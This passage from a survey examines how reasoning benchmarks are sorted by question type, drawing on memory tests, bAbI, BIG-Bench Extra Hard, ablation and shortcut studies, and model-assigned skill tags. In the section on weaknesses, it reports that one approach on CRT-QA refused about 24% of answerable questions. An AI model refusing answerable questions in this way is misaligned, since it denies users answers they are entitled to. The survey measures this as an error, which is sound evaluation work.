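The best method reached 60.11% overall. *Texts or Images?* (2025) reused some of the questions to study whether models read tables better as text or as pictures. More recent tests use other categories. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) found that models were much worse at subtraction and correlation than at counting and looking things up. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026) reports scores of 85.42% for fact checking, 64.48% for numerical reasoning and 26.63% for data analysis.

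The three scores use different measures, so the size of that last drop may be misleading. Fact checking requires an exact match, while some data analysis questions accept any number within 10% and others are scored by how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, so a good analysis in different words would score badly. Small groups of questions also remain common. *AraTable* (2025), a test on Arabic tables, has 79 mathematical questions and only 17 temporal ones. A system that gets 9 of the 17 right has an interval of 31% to 74%.

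### Remembering a long record

Some of the magazine questions ask children to recall something from their own lives. Chatbots have no such memories, so newer tests give every system the same long record of someone's life or conversations and ask about that instead.

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own long history of chats between a user and an assistant. Its designers sorted the questions into six types, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes what each type requires, such as recovering a single fact or working out the order of events. Some questions can't be answered from the chats, and *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) explains that the right response is to decline to answer them.

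Most systems evaluated on this test combine a language model with a memory program, which saves notes from the chats and looks them up later. The table gives scores for five of these systems, the first four as reported in *MemReader* (2026) and the last in *Eywa* (2026).

| What the question asks for | Questions | MIRIX | Zep | Mem0 | Memobase | Eywa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the user mentioned | 70 | 73% | 93% | 83% | 93% | 100% |
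| A fact the assistant mentioned | 56 | 64% | 75% | 27% | 23% | 73% |
| A preference of the user | 30 | 53% | 53% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Facts from several sessions | 133 | 30% | 47% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| A fact that later changed | 78 | 53% | 74% | 67% | 90% | 96% |
| Times and dates | 133 | 26% | 54% | 72% | 76% | 87% |
| All | 500 | 43% | 64% | 66% | 72% | 88% |

The hardest question type depends on the program. Zep does well on facts that the assistant mentioned and badly on preferences, while Mem0 does the reverse. Recalling what the assistant said takes no harder reasoning than recalling what the user said. Mem0 and Memobase probably score so low on recalling the assistant's statements because they mostly save notes about the user. The scores for this type therefore reflect what a program stores more than how a model reasons.

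Eywa's paper sorts the program's 59 failures by cause. In 51 of them, the program had not saved the fact, had not retrieved it, or had dropped it before the language model saw it. Seven required combining several memories. In only one did the model have the evidence and fail to use it. The paper describes its results as a test of whether the retrieved memories were sufficient, so they may not be strictly comparable with the other results.

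*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about temporal questions. Its system answered only 39.3% of them correctly even though it showed the model the dates, and the paper attributes this to mistakes in ordering events and calculating with dates. Each account could be right about its own system. *Cognis* (2026), another memory program, scored 84.2% on temporal questions, so it would be wrong to say that language models in general can't answer them.

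Answers to different types of questions also aren't graded by the same standard. A language model judges the answers, and its instructions in *DeferMem* (2026) allow a count of days, weeks or months to be off by one, such as 13 days instead of 14, but only on temporal questions. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) argues that the questions about changed facts don't test updating a memory over time, because the old and new facts are both in one prompt and the model only has to choose the new one.

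Some of the newest breakdowns are among the smallest. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) tested its search on ten LongMemEval questions of each type. The search found the right memory for eight of the questions about changed facts and five of the temporal ones. The confidence intervals, 49% to 94% and 24% to 76%, overlap too much to show which type is harder for the system.

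*CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses diaries, emails and social media posts instead of chats. Language models wrote these records, which cover one to three years in the lives of ten invented people. The questions are written as if a close friend were asking them. The eight question types include recalling a fact, explaining why someone changed, imagining how life would have gone after a different choice, and recognizing that the record doesn't give an answer. The paper gives the number of questions as 1,183 in one place and about 5,000 in another.

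The table shows small models' multiple-choice accuracy and the ratings of their free-text answers. A language model rated these answers from 0 to 1 for being truthful and using the person's memories. The "Retrieved" entries give the range across three memory programs that each fetched five items.

| | Right evidence supplied | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 86% | 78–80% |
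| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 90% | 85–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 0.70 | 0.44–0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini, free text | 0.83 | 0.65–0.70 |

The answer format strongly affects how much bad retrieval seems to lower scores. GPT-4o mini lost only two to four points on multiple choice when it had to rely on a memory program, although the programs found only about half to two-thirds of the relevant memories, probably because the options let it guess well without the evidence. Retrieving more items didn't always help. Llama's accuracy with the simplest program fell from 79% to 69% as the number of items rose from 5 to 20, apparently because irrelevant items distracted it.

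Hu and colleagues compared the types using the simplest program, which just fetches the most similar entries. Retrieval was worst for questions about how someone changed over a long period, because the evidence is spread over months, but the models answered these questions fairly well once they had part of it. For unanswerable questions, the program easily found entries on the subject, but the models gave the worst answers of any type because they made something up instead of saying that the record didn't contain the answer. Scores for the answers alone would not show that the first type fails mainly at retrieval and the second at answering.

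One question asked what would have happened if a father had not opened up to his daughter. The program retrieved the decisive diary entry, in which she says she fears her parents will divorce. Even with this entry, the model chose an answer that followed a familiar story, about a strict father who lectures her about grades and hires a counsellor.

### Weaknesses that recur and weaknesses that have closed

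Models no longer have much trouble looking up a single stated fact. Eywa and *Cognis* both correctly answered every LongMemEval question about a fact the user had mentioned. Some kinds of inference are no longer much of a problem either. *CausalDS* (2026) gave twelve models data analysis problems, and all twelve, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, worked out the causal structure without error. Their remaining mistakes were wrong conclusions, wrong estimates and failures to submit a usable answer.

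Models repeatedly do poorly on chains of calculation. This weakness stood out in FRAMES and CRT-QA, and again in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), where three research agents did worst on a criterion called execution precision and often carried an early mathematical error through to the end. That criterion rates the finished work, not the type of reasoning a question requires. Running code clearly helps, so the weakness depends partly on which tools a model has.

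Combining scattered evidence also remains harder than finding one piece of it. In *TABVERSE* (2026), the strongest models that read tables as images often scored over 80% on easy questions and under 40% on hard ones. These scores are split by difficulty, not reasoning type, but the hard questions tend to require combining more evidence. On LongMemEval, scores are lower for questions that draw on several sessions than for questions about one fact from the user in every column of the table. The gap is 16 points for Eywa and 43 for MIRIX.

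Models also struggle to recognize when a question has no answer. This happens on CloneMem and on LoCoMo, another test of memory for long conversations, where *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* found the lowest scores on questions about things nobody had said. On CRT-QA, the published rates imply that the best approach identified about 83% of the unanswerable questions but also refused about 24% of the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have counted every refusal as correct and missed this second error.

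Most of these scores come from older or smaller models, because the researchers were usually comparing memory programs or prompting methods, not models. Scores by reasoning type are rare for the strongest models of late 2026, which may not share GPT-4o mini's weaknesses.

The nearest evidence on planning concerns where agents go wrong, not questions that require planning. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) had agents try to rediscover published scientific results by running their own experiments. A language model then compared each agent's log with the original paper and decided where each false claim had originated. Most errors came from planning the research, for example drifting from the goal or the method, and from drawing conclusions that the results didn't support. These labels describe what the agents did, so nobody has to decide whether a task "requires" planning, but their accuracy depends on how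 well the language model read logs that can run to thousands of lines.

There is even less evidence on simulation. Tang's trap questions, such as the one about returning a rental car, come closest to testing it. But Tang chose them to make models fail, so the scores can't be compared with scores for ordinary questions that require imagining what happens next.

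## Experiments that test whether a question needs its assigned reasoning

A score on "comparison" questions is evidence about a model's ability to compare only if there is no easier way to answer them. To look for easier ways, some researchers generate questions by computer so that the answer should depend on one type of reasoning, and others run ablation tests on existing questions. Both methods test how little reasoning is enough to reach the answer.

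### Stories written by a simulation

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks made of very short stories and questions about them. As in software testing, each task is meant to check one skill as simply and as separately from the others as possible. The skills include combining two or three facts, counting, deduction, induction, judging sizes and finding a path between rooms.

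A program writes the stories by simulating a small world, much like a text adventure game. It tracks where each person and object is, who is carrying what, and who is hungry. Characters move around, pick things up, drop them and hand them over, and the program blocks impossible actions, such as taking an object that someone else is holding. For the two-fact task, John might go to the playground and pick up the football while Bob goes to the kitchen. The program turns these actions into sentences, varying the verbs a little ("picked up", "got", "grabbed"), and asks where the football is. It can use its record of the world to work out the right answer and identify which sentences a reader needs.

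With this method, the designer chooses a reasoning type and then creates questions to test it, so each question's intended reasoning type is known. The method can also produce unlimited questions. Weston and colleagues used 1,000 test questions per task, which puts the margin of error at about three percentage points or less. They counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they call arbitrary.

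The table shows how this helped them repair a memory network, a type of neural network that stores the sentences of a story and picks out the ones that match the question. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Example question | Before | After | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? | 20 | 100 | Letting the network pick out more than two sentences |
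| Relations between two things | What is the bedroom north of? | 71 | 100 | Representing word order |
| Yes/no questions | Is John in the playground? | 47 | 100 | A more flexible way of matching sentences to answers |
| Deduction | Sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep. What is she afraid of? | 74 | 100 | Representing word order |

The first row shows the kind of diagnosis the tasks were built for. The network could use only two facts, so it failed when it needed three. In the last row, the network treated each sentence as an unordered collection of words, so it presumably couldn't tell "cats are afraid of dogs" from "dogs are afraid of cats". A developer who took the score of 74 to mean that the network was bad at deduction would have tried to improve its deduction instead of its handling of word order. Weston and colleagues hadn't expected the yes/no failure, which they traced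 to the way the network scored possible answers. Generating the questions controls what a correct solver has to do, but a system can still fail for some other reason.

The tasks also differ in story length, not just in the named skill. According to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), the stories average 6 sentences in the one-fact task, about 16 in the two-fact task and 52 in the three-fact task. A system that does worse as the number of facts rises may do so only because the stories are longer. This explanation is unlikely for the memory network, since it solved the three-fact task once it could pick out more sentences. It is harder to rule out for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the story word by word. The LSTM scored 50%, 20% and 20% on the three tasks, and with about six places to choose from, 20% is close to guessing.

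### The price of artificial questions

The bAbI stories use only about 150 different words, and a typical task has four characters, six places and three objects. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) notes that this simplicity makes the tasks suitable for systematic testing but may limit how far the results generalize.

Because the program reuses the same few patterns, a system can also learn the patterns instead of the skill. One task asks why a character did something, such as why John went to the kitchen, and the answer is that he was hungry. A system that has learned to connect kitchens with hunger can answer without reading the story. This may be why a simple classifier based on short runs of words scored 76% on this task but averaged only 34% across all 20, and why the LSTM scored 91% on it but averaged 49%.

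Weston and colleagues also used the unlimited supply of questions to measure how many examples a system needs before it passes. Their best memory network needed 100 to 500 examples to learn most of the tasks it passed, but 10,000 to learn to count the objects someone is holding. Even with 10,000 examples, it failed to learn path finding and the relative positions of shapes. Someone who understands counting doesn't need thousands of examples to answer the counting questions, so a high score after that much training is weaker evidence of the skill than the same score after a few hundred examples.

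They thought that a system failing a task would probably also fail real questions that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system passing all 20 tasks might still be far from full reasoning. This is sensible, although the deduction result shows that failures need interpreting too.

### A harder set sorted by skill

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) is a set of tasks for current language models, each meant to test one skill. The best models had come to score almost perfectly on many tasks in its predecessor, BIG-Bench Hard. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), the new set replaces each of the 23 old tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, such as making a long chain of deductions, keeping track of objects and time in a long text, or learning a new rule from examples. Each task has 200 problems, except for one with 120, for a total of 4,520.

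Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a score of 74.4% for that model, which anyone can download, and 19.3% for the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B from the previous generation. Gemma 3 answered without a reasoning mode, so some of the gain probably comes from letting the newer model write out its reasoning first. The smallest Gemma 4 model scores 21.9%. The source lists only overall scores, so it doesn't show which skills improved.

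An average can hide large differences between tasks, so researchers often also report the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score over the tasks. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has an average of 20.3% and a harmonic mean of 8.7%, so it must do far worse on some skills than on others.

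A low score on these tasks doesn't always indicate poor reasoning either. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.1%, almost the same as Llama 3.3. But the scoring program could not find an answer in 58.3% of GPT-OSS's outputs, compared with 4.3% of Llama's, and it counted these as wrong. Dividing each score by the share of outputs with a readable answer gives about 46% for GPT-OSS and 21% for Llama. The 46% is probably too high, since GPT-OSS may have failed to finish on the harder problems, but the two models clearly failed in different ways.

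A model can also get answers right by guessing. *ReSyn* (2026) compared a small language model with a program that always gives the most common answer to each task. The program got a higher overall score, and the model beat it on only 3 of the 23 tasks. After training on computer-generated reasoning problems, the model beat it on 7 tasks and its score rose by about 27%, to 14.29%. On the other 16 tasks, the model still did no better than the program, which doesn't read the problem, so those scores can't show whether the model has any of the skills the tasks are named after.

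Designing a task around a skill also doesn't prove that solvers need that skill. Testing this requires removing whatever the skill works on and measuring how the score changes.

### Taking away what the reasoning needs

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Saku Sugawara and three colleagues tested whether questions require particular skills. They listed 12 skills and paired each with an ablation, which removes the information that the skill would use. For arithmetic, they replaced every number in the passage with a random one. To test whether a question requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, they deleted the pronouns.

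Let x be a question with its passage, y the right answer, f a system and σ the ablation for some skill. If

f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y

then the system can answer the question with or without the information, and the question is solvable without the skill. One system is enough to establish this. The converse doesn't follow. If the system gets the question wrong after the removal, then this system couldn't do without the information, but another system might. Nothing follows from questions that the system got wrong in the first place, so the method needs a system that does fairly well to begin with.

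The researchers used BERT-large, a strong Google language model of the time, after training it further on each of ten datasets. For six of the twelve ablations, the table gives the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over the datasets.

| Skill | What they did to the passage | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding function words such as "the" and "of" | Removed them, leaving only content words | 89.2% |
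| Understanding how words combine in a sentence | Shuffled the words inside each sentence | 78.5% |
| Following how sentences connect | Shuffled the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic | Replaced numbers with random ones | 97.2% |
| Working out whom pronouns refer to | Removed the pronouns | 99.1% |
| Reasoning about stated causes | Removed words such as "because" | 99.6% |

A more extreme ablation replaced every word with a code for its part of speech and a number, using the same code for a word throughout a passage. "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became "@noun27 @noun28 @noun29". BERT-large trained on this coded text still achieved an F1 score of 61.2 on SQuAD v1.1, the original version of the Wikipedia reading test, compared with 91.5 on ordinary text. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected answer, up to a maximum of 100. Because the codes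 hid the words' meanings, the model could only match strings of codes in the question to the passage and rely on the answer being likely to appear nearby.

The same treatment had a much larger effect on HotpotQA, where the score fell from 63.6 to 16.8. That dataset gives the reader eight irrelevant paragraphs along with the two needed. Without the irrelevant paragraphs, the score was 56.4 on the coded version and 76.3 on the ordinary one. So the same question can be solvable by matching patterns in a short text and much harder to solve that way in a longer one.

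### How much the percentages prove

The small losses in the last three rows of the table show that the ten datasets are poor tests of arithmetic, pronouns and causes for a system like BERT-large, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The loss for arithmetic was 2.8%, but most questions in the datasets probably involve no calculation, so changing the numbers could hardly affect them. BERT-large may still need the numbers in questions about quantities. DROP, the reading test designed for calculation, wasn't among the ten. The losses also don't show whether questions tagged with these three types have the wrong tags, which would take a separate ablation on the tagged questions alone.

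Lucky guesses also count as solving a question without the skill. On four-option questions, a system that guesses will be right a quarter of the time whatever the researchers remove. BERT-large scored 52.7% on the Challenge Set of school science questions, so if an ablation had reduced it to pure guessing, it would still have kept 47% of its score. To allow for this, the table subtracts the guessing rate from both the ablated and original scores before dividing the first by the second. It covers the five multiple-choice datasets and uses the scores after the words within each sentence were shuffled. The last column is a recalculation that isn't in the original study.

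| Dataset | Original | Words shuffled | Score kept | Kept, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge Set (school science) | 52.7 | 46.4 | 88% | 77% |
| MCTest (children's stories) | 87.8 | 70.6 | 80% | 73% |
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences) | 78.0 | 71.4 | 92% | 76% |
| RACE (English exams) | 68.8 | 59.7 | 87% | 79% |
| SWAG (choosing what happens next) | 85.4 | 80.3 | 94% | 92% |

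The conclusion still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. BERT-large could do most of what it did on these tests without information about the order of the words in a sentence. SWAG is a special case because a language model wrote its answer options after training on a collection of books that was also part of BERT's training text. The researchers suspect that this overlap let BERT recognize the right option.

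The definition applies to single questions, but the published percentages compare total scores. A correct answer that the system gains after the removal can therefore offset one that it loses.

The researchers also showed that a failure after an ablation is weak evidence that a question needs the removed information, because the model may fail only because the altered text is unfamiliar. BERT-large, trained on normal text, kept 78.5% of its original score when tested on scrambled sentences. When they trained it on scrambled sentences as well, it kept 91.8%. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, its score with scrambled sentences rose from 53.0 to 68.3, against 77.4 on normal text. The first result alone would have suggested that many more questions required word order than actually did.

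### Whether people can still answer

The researchers judged whether a human reader could still find a reason for the answer after the ablations, using 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE that BERT-large had answered correctly. With only the content words left, a reader could solve all of the SQuAD questions and 95% of the RACE questions, so even people hardly needed grammar to answer them.

When all the words of the passage were shuffled, people could solve only 30% of the RACE questions, while BERT-large still got 75% right. One passage describes a teacher who begins his class by calling up each pupil for compliments and a high-five. The shuffled version is unreadable, but the model still picked the option that he praises his students one by one. It was probably using some regularity in the answer options that a person wouldn't notice. For questions like this, the reasoning type an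 annotator assigns can be what people need to answer the question but not what the model uses.

One objection to ablation tests is that a reader may be able to guess the missing information and then reason with it as usual. Anyone who sees "cat sat mat" can supply the missing words, so deleting them doesn't stop the reader from using grammar. In samples of 20 questions, the researchers found that people could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but that none of these questions needed those words for the answer. This is a reasonable check but a limited one, because the samples were small and it tested people rather than the model, which might fill gaps differently.

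An earlier experiment by Sugawara and colleagues removed most of the question instead of part of the passage. A question that begins with "when" may have only one possible answer if the passage contains a single date. On SQuAD, a system that saw only the first four words of each question scored 44.6, compared with 77.2 for the full question. The drop was much smaller on WikiHop, a dataset built by chaining facts together, whose questions look like database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The system scored 49.3 with the full entry and 47.5 with only the first item, so it did almost as well without knowing whose citizenship the question was about, even though the designers intended the reasoning to start from that person.

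### Multi-step questions answered in one step

Questions designed to need several steps, such as those in WikiHop, seem particularly open to shortcuts. The HotpotQA question about the population of Smyrna is a typical case. The passage gives population figures for both 2010 and 2013, and a system can choose the right one by matching the word "2010" in the question. Schlegel and colleagues propose searching for such shortcuts automatically by counting the words that the question shares with each sentence, measuring the longest phrase they have in common, and checking whether any word of the question occurs in just one sentence.

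Two research groups measured how common such shortcuts are in HotpotQA. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that can't combine paragraphs. It uses BERT to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer from each, and returns the answer from the paragraph it estimates is most likely to contain one. This system got an F1 score of 67.1, while the best systems published by then, most of them designed for multi-step questions, scored just under 70.

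Min and colleagues then read 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other, and sorted them by whether a reader needed both paragraphs.

| Kind of question | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | 27% |
| One paragraph is enough because the others are too different | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in a certain film hold? | 35% |
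| One paragraph is enough because part of the question is redundant | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26% |
| Never needed two steps | When did the band Poison release a certain album? | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | | 4% |

In the Corliss Archer question, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an actress with a government position, so the reader never has to find out who was in the film. If another paragraph described a different actress who became an ambassador, the question would need both steps. In the Kaiser Ventures question, the company had only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary whatever the other paragraphs contain. An annotator who saw only the questions would probably tag the first three kinds as multi-step.

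Comparison questions needed their assigned reasoning much more often. Min and colleagues sorted these questions with simple rules and found that 45% clearly need both paragraphs. One example asks whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Another 36% need both in some contexts. The single-paragraph system scored about 55 on these two groups, close to what it would get by picking one of the two names at random. It scored 70.5 on the 17% that one paragraph can answer. In this dataset, the comparison tag is therefore a better guide than the bridge tag to what a system must do, even though the designers meant both kinds to need two steps.

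One remedy is to choose irrelevant paragraphs that are harder to dismiss. Min and colleagues took 50 similar paragraphs for each question and kept the eight that their own system found most convincing. With these paragraphs, the system's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on questions with the new paragraphs raised the score to 60.1, although it still could not combine information from different paragraphs, so it had found new shortcuts to replace some of those it had lost.

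### Checking whether a system connects the facts

When a system that can't combine paragraphs still gets questions right that were meant to require combining them, it shows that shortcuts exist, but not whether other systems take them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that works on any system. Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started, and the text says that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A system can use the first fact to find the second, but it can also answer correctly by looking for any country that became independent, because India is the only one mentioned.

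For a question with two needed facts, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the first fact from the text and record the system's answer and how confident it is.
2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and record the same again.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers. If it is right, the system can answer without ever seeing both facts together.

Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points were left after they subtracted those it could get this way. A much simpler network from 2018 had about as many left, so nearly all of XLNet's advantage came from questions it could answer without connecting the facts. As a check, they ran the test on a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time, and they correctly classified nearly all of its score as disconnected.

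They also proposed a harder version of the dataset, in which a system must say whether the text has enough information to answer. Each question comes in three forms, one with both facts and two with one fact missing, and the system gets credit only if it judges all three correctly. A system that never connects facts shouldn't be able to detect that one is missing. When they trained XLNet specifically to succeed by disconnected reasoning, it scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones. The lower score is an improvement, but it is still high for a method the new version was meant to defeat.

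### Does a shortcut make the tag wrong?

Even when a program can answer a question by a shortcut, the question's tag may still be right about the reasoning people need. For the shuffled exam passages, this is a good defense of the tags, because most people couldn't use the model's shortcut.

The defense is weaker for HotpotQA. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language technology 200 bridge questions with one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs removed. The students scored 82.1, compared with 87.4 for another group who saw all ten paragraphs, so people could use most of the shortcuts too. A conscientious reader given both paragraphs would probably still read both. But then the tag describes a habit rather than something the question requires, and a reader in a hurry might skip the step.

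The students' scores also suggest caution in interpreting XLNet's results. By a similar subtraction, only about 5 of the students' 87 points came from combining paragraphs, though graduate students can clearly combine two facts. They answered most of the questions without doing so because the questions didn't require it. Likewise, the 17.5 points left for XLNet are the part of its score that can count as evidence of connecting facts, but they don't measure how often it connected facts when it was given both. The result is stronger evidence about HotpotQA as a test of multi-step reasoning than about what XLNet could do on a better test.

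### What changes with current language models

These ablation studies used models from before 2021, which were trained on thousands of questions from the dataset being tested. Their conclusions about the questions still hold, because one system is enough to show that a question can be solved without a skill. If BERT-large could answer a SQuAD question from its content words alone, the question is still solvable that way. But the results can't show whether a newer model would use the same shortcut. A model that has never trained on the dataset may not have learned its regularities, and it may also be good enough at the intended reasoning not to need them.

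A bigger problem is that current models already know many of the facts being tested. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged that their test is unfair to a system that already knows one of the facts. A system that knows the Cold War began in 1947 can read only the sentence about India and still connect the two facts properly, but the test would count this as disconnected. This was a side issue in 2020, but today's language models have almost certainly read about the Cold War and Smyrna many times, so removing a passage no longer removes the information. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* suggests using fictional texts for this reason. The simulated worlds of bAbI have the same advantage, since a model can't know in advance where John left the football, although it may well have seen the story patterns, which have been public since 2015.

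Another option is to change a question so that the right answer changes too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues did this by reversing the comparing word in questions such as which of two films came out earlier. A system that ignores the word and always names the same film will get one version right and the other wrong. Random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time. The test works even if the system already knows the release dates, because it still has to compare them. However, the test is narrow. The questions contained only six different comparing words, and the researchers gave the models only the sentences with the relevant facts, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find those facts.

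The same idea is harder to apply to other types. Reversing "earlier" means changing one word, but few planning or simulation questions contain a single word that can be swapped to give a new, equally definite answer. For pronouns, Ray Choudhury and colleagues had to write an extra sentence by hand for each of 100 passages, so that the right answer changed while the old one remained in the text as a distractor.

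## Types assigned by language models

People assigned most of the tags described so far, usually for a few hundred questions at a time. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the researchers usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions for a single ability. At that rate, one person would have needed between 2,900 and 5,800 hours to rate all 16,108 questions on 18 scales. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead.

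Labeling questions by hand is also difficult because many benchmarks now use questions that only a specialist can answer, and someone who can't solve a problem will struggle to list what solving it requires. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, give this as a reason for relying on strong models to tag questions.

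Researchers can write the types and rules themselves and have a model apply them to every question. Anyone can then use the same scheme on another test and compare the results. *Scales++* (2025), for example, reuses 16 of the 18 scales, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose small sets of questions that make testing cheaper. Researchers can instead let the model propose the types, which takes less preparation but makes the list depend on the questions it was given.

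### Letting the model propose the types

*Autodata* describes a system from Meta in which language models write questions for training other models. In mathematics and physics, the system looks for problems that a small model tends to get wrong and a much larger one gets right. To find out what kinds of problem this produced, the researchers had a model propose types for a sample of 200 and merge the resulting 98 types into 11. They then had it sort 1,000 problems into the 11 types, and 687 received a valid tag.

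With 98 types for 200 problems, there are about two problems per type, so some types have to be merged. But merging can hide differences in ability. If the model puts integrals and limits under one heading, the breakdown won't show that a system can do one but not the other.

The 313 problems without a valid tag are a bigger concern. If one type accounts for 137 of the 687 tagged problems, or 20%, its share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14% to 45%, depending on how many of the untagged problems belong to it. The untagged problems may well be unusual, since unusual problems are the hardest to fit into a list made from a sample. Like Mueller and Minsky's tags, the list is also tailored to the problems it came from. Another sample might produce a different set of 11 types, which would make the two breakdowns impossible to compare.

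### Skills shared by many tests

Moayeri and colleagues also let the model name the types, but had it solve each question first. They prompted GPT-4o to work step by step, using one skill per step, to state the evidence and conclusion of each step, and to give each skill at least three names, from general to specific. The prompt's worked example asks which musical scale two notes on a picture of sheet music belong to. One step is recognizing the treble clef, and the names for that skill are perception, visual recognition, symbol identification and treble clef recognition. The specific names are more informative, while the general names produce large groups of questions.

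GPT-4o tagged about 46,000 questions from 12 tests, 11 of which include pictures, with the skills they require. It produced 690,000 tags with 128,000 different names. The researchers merged names only when a text-similarity program rated them almost identical, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation". This left 332 skills with at least 100 questions each. Pooling the tests helped a lot because a skill that is rare in each one may be common enough across all 12.

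Three other models checked which tags were relevant. The tags were mixed with an equal number of decoys, which were skills that GPT-4o had listed for other questions. The models accepted 94.1% of the real tags and few of the decoys. People who checked 640 skills accepted 95.7% and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that the tags aren't nonsense, but the test is easy to pass. "Visual recognition", for example, is relevant to almost any question with a picture. The decoys also had to differ clearly from the real tags, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o confuses similar types such as planning and simulation, which human annotators have trouble telling apart. And people will probably approve a suggested tag more often than they would choose it themselves.

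The groups revealed differences that the overall scores had hidden. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was 16.7% more accurate at identifying traffic signals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved by nearly 50% over Claude 3 Opus on several legal skills. Most of these differences concern subject matter, though. "Applying constitutional law" is at least as much a knowledge type as a reasoning type, and a model could do badly on it because its training data contained less law.

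A model can also score low on one skill because it is weak at another skill that the same questions require. Moayeri and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by asking about single steps on their own, with questions such as "What are the notes?" They wrote 20 of these questions for each of 60 skills and had each model answer each question five times. A model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once. Models contradicted themselves more often on the skills where they scored low (a correlation of −0.675), so many of the low scores probably reflect weakness in the named skill.

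### Rating how much a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates each question on 18 scales, with levels from 0 (the question doesn't need the ability) to 5 or more. A yes-or-no tag for arithmetic would give 7 + 5 and a competition problem the same label. Eleven of the scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, or working out what other people believe, and five are for knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person, because both can make a question harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

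Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes some from the scale for reasoning about space and physical objects:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copying text from one document to another without considering the layout |
| 3 | Picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind |
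| 5 | Writing instructions for assembling a complex mechanical device |

The researchers gave GPT-4o one rubric and one question per prompt and instructed it to reason step by step, then give a whole number from 0 to 5. They repeated this for each of the 18 scales.

Each level is meant to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For school subjects, the levels run from elementary school to graduate study. Nobody has confirmed the rule's proportions in the general population. A later project has tried to anchor the levels in worldwide human results, but the follow-up describes its extrapolations as too fragile to use.

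### How closely GPT-4o matched people

For the human check, the researchers sampled 50 questions per scale. Five of the researchers rated the questions, with three rating each one. They then met to discuss any question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote.

They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 − s²/σ², where s² is the variance of the ratings that one question received and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose among the levels at random. For six levels, σ² is 35/12, or about 2.92. The average r_WG was 0.83 among the people before their meeting and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's. Researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as good agreement.

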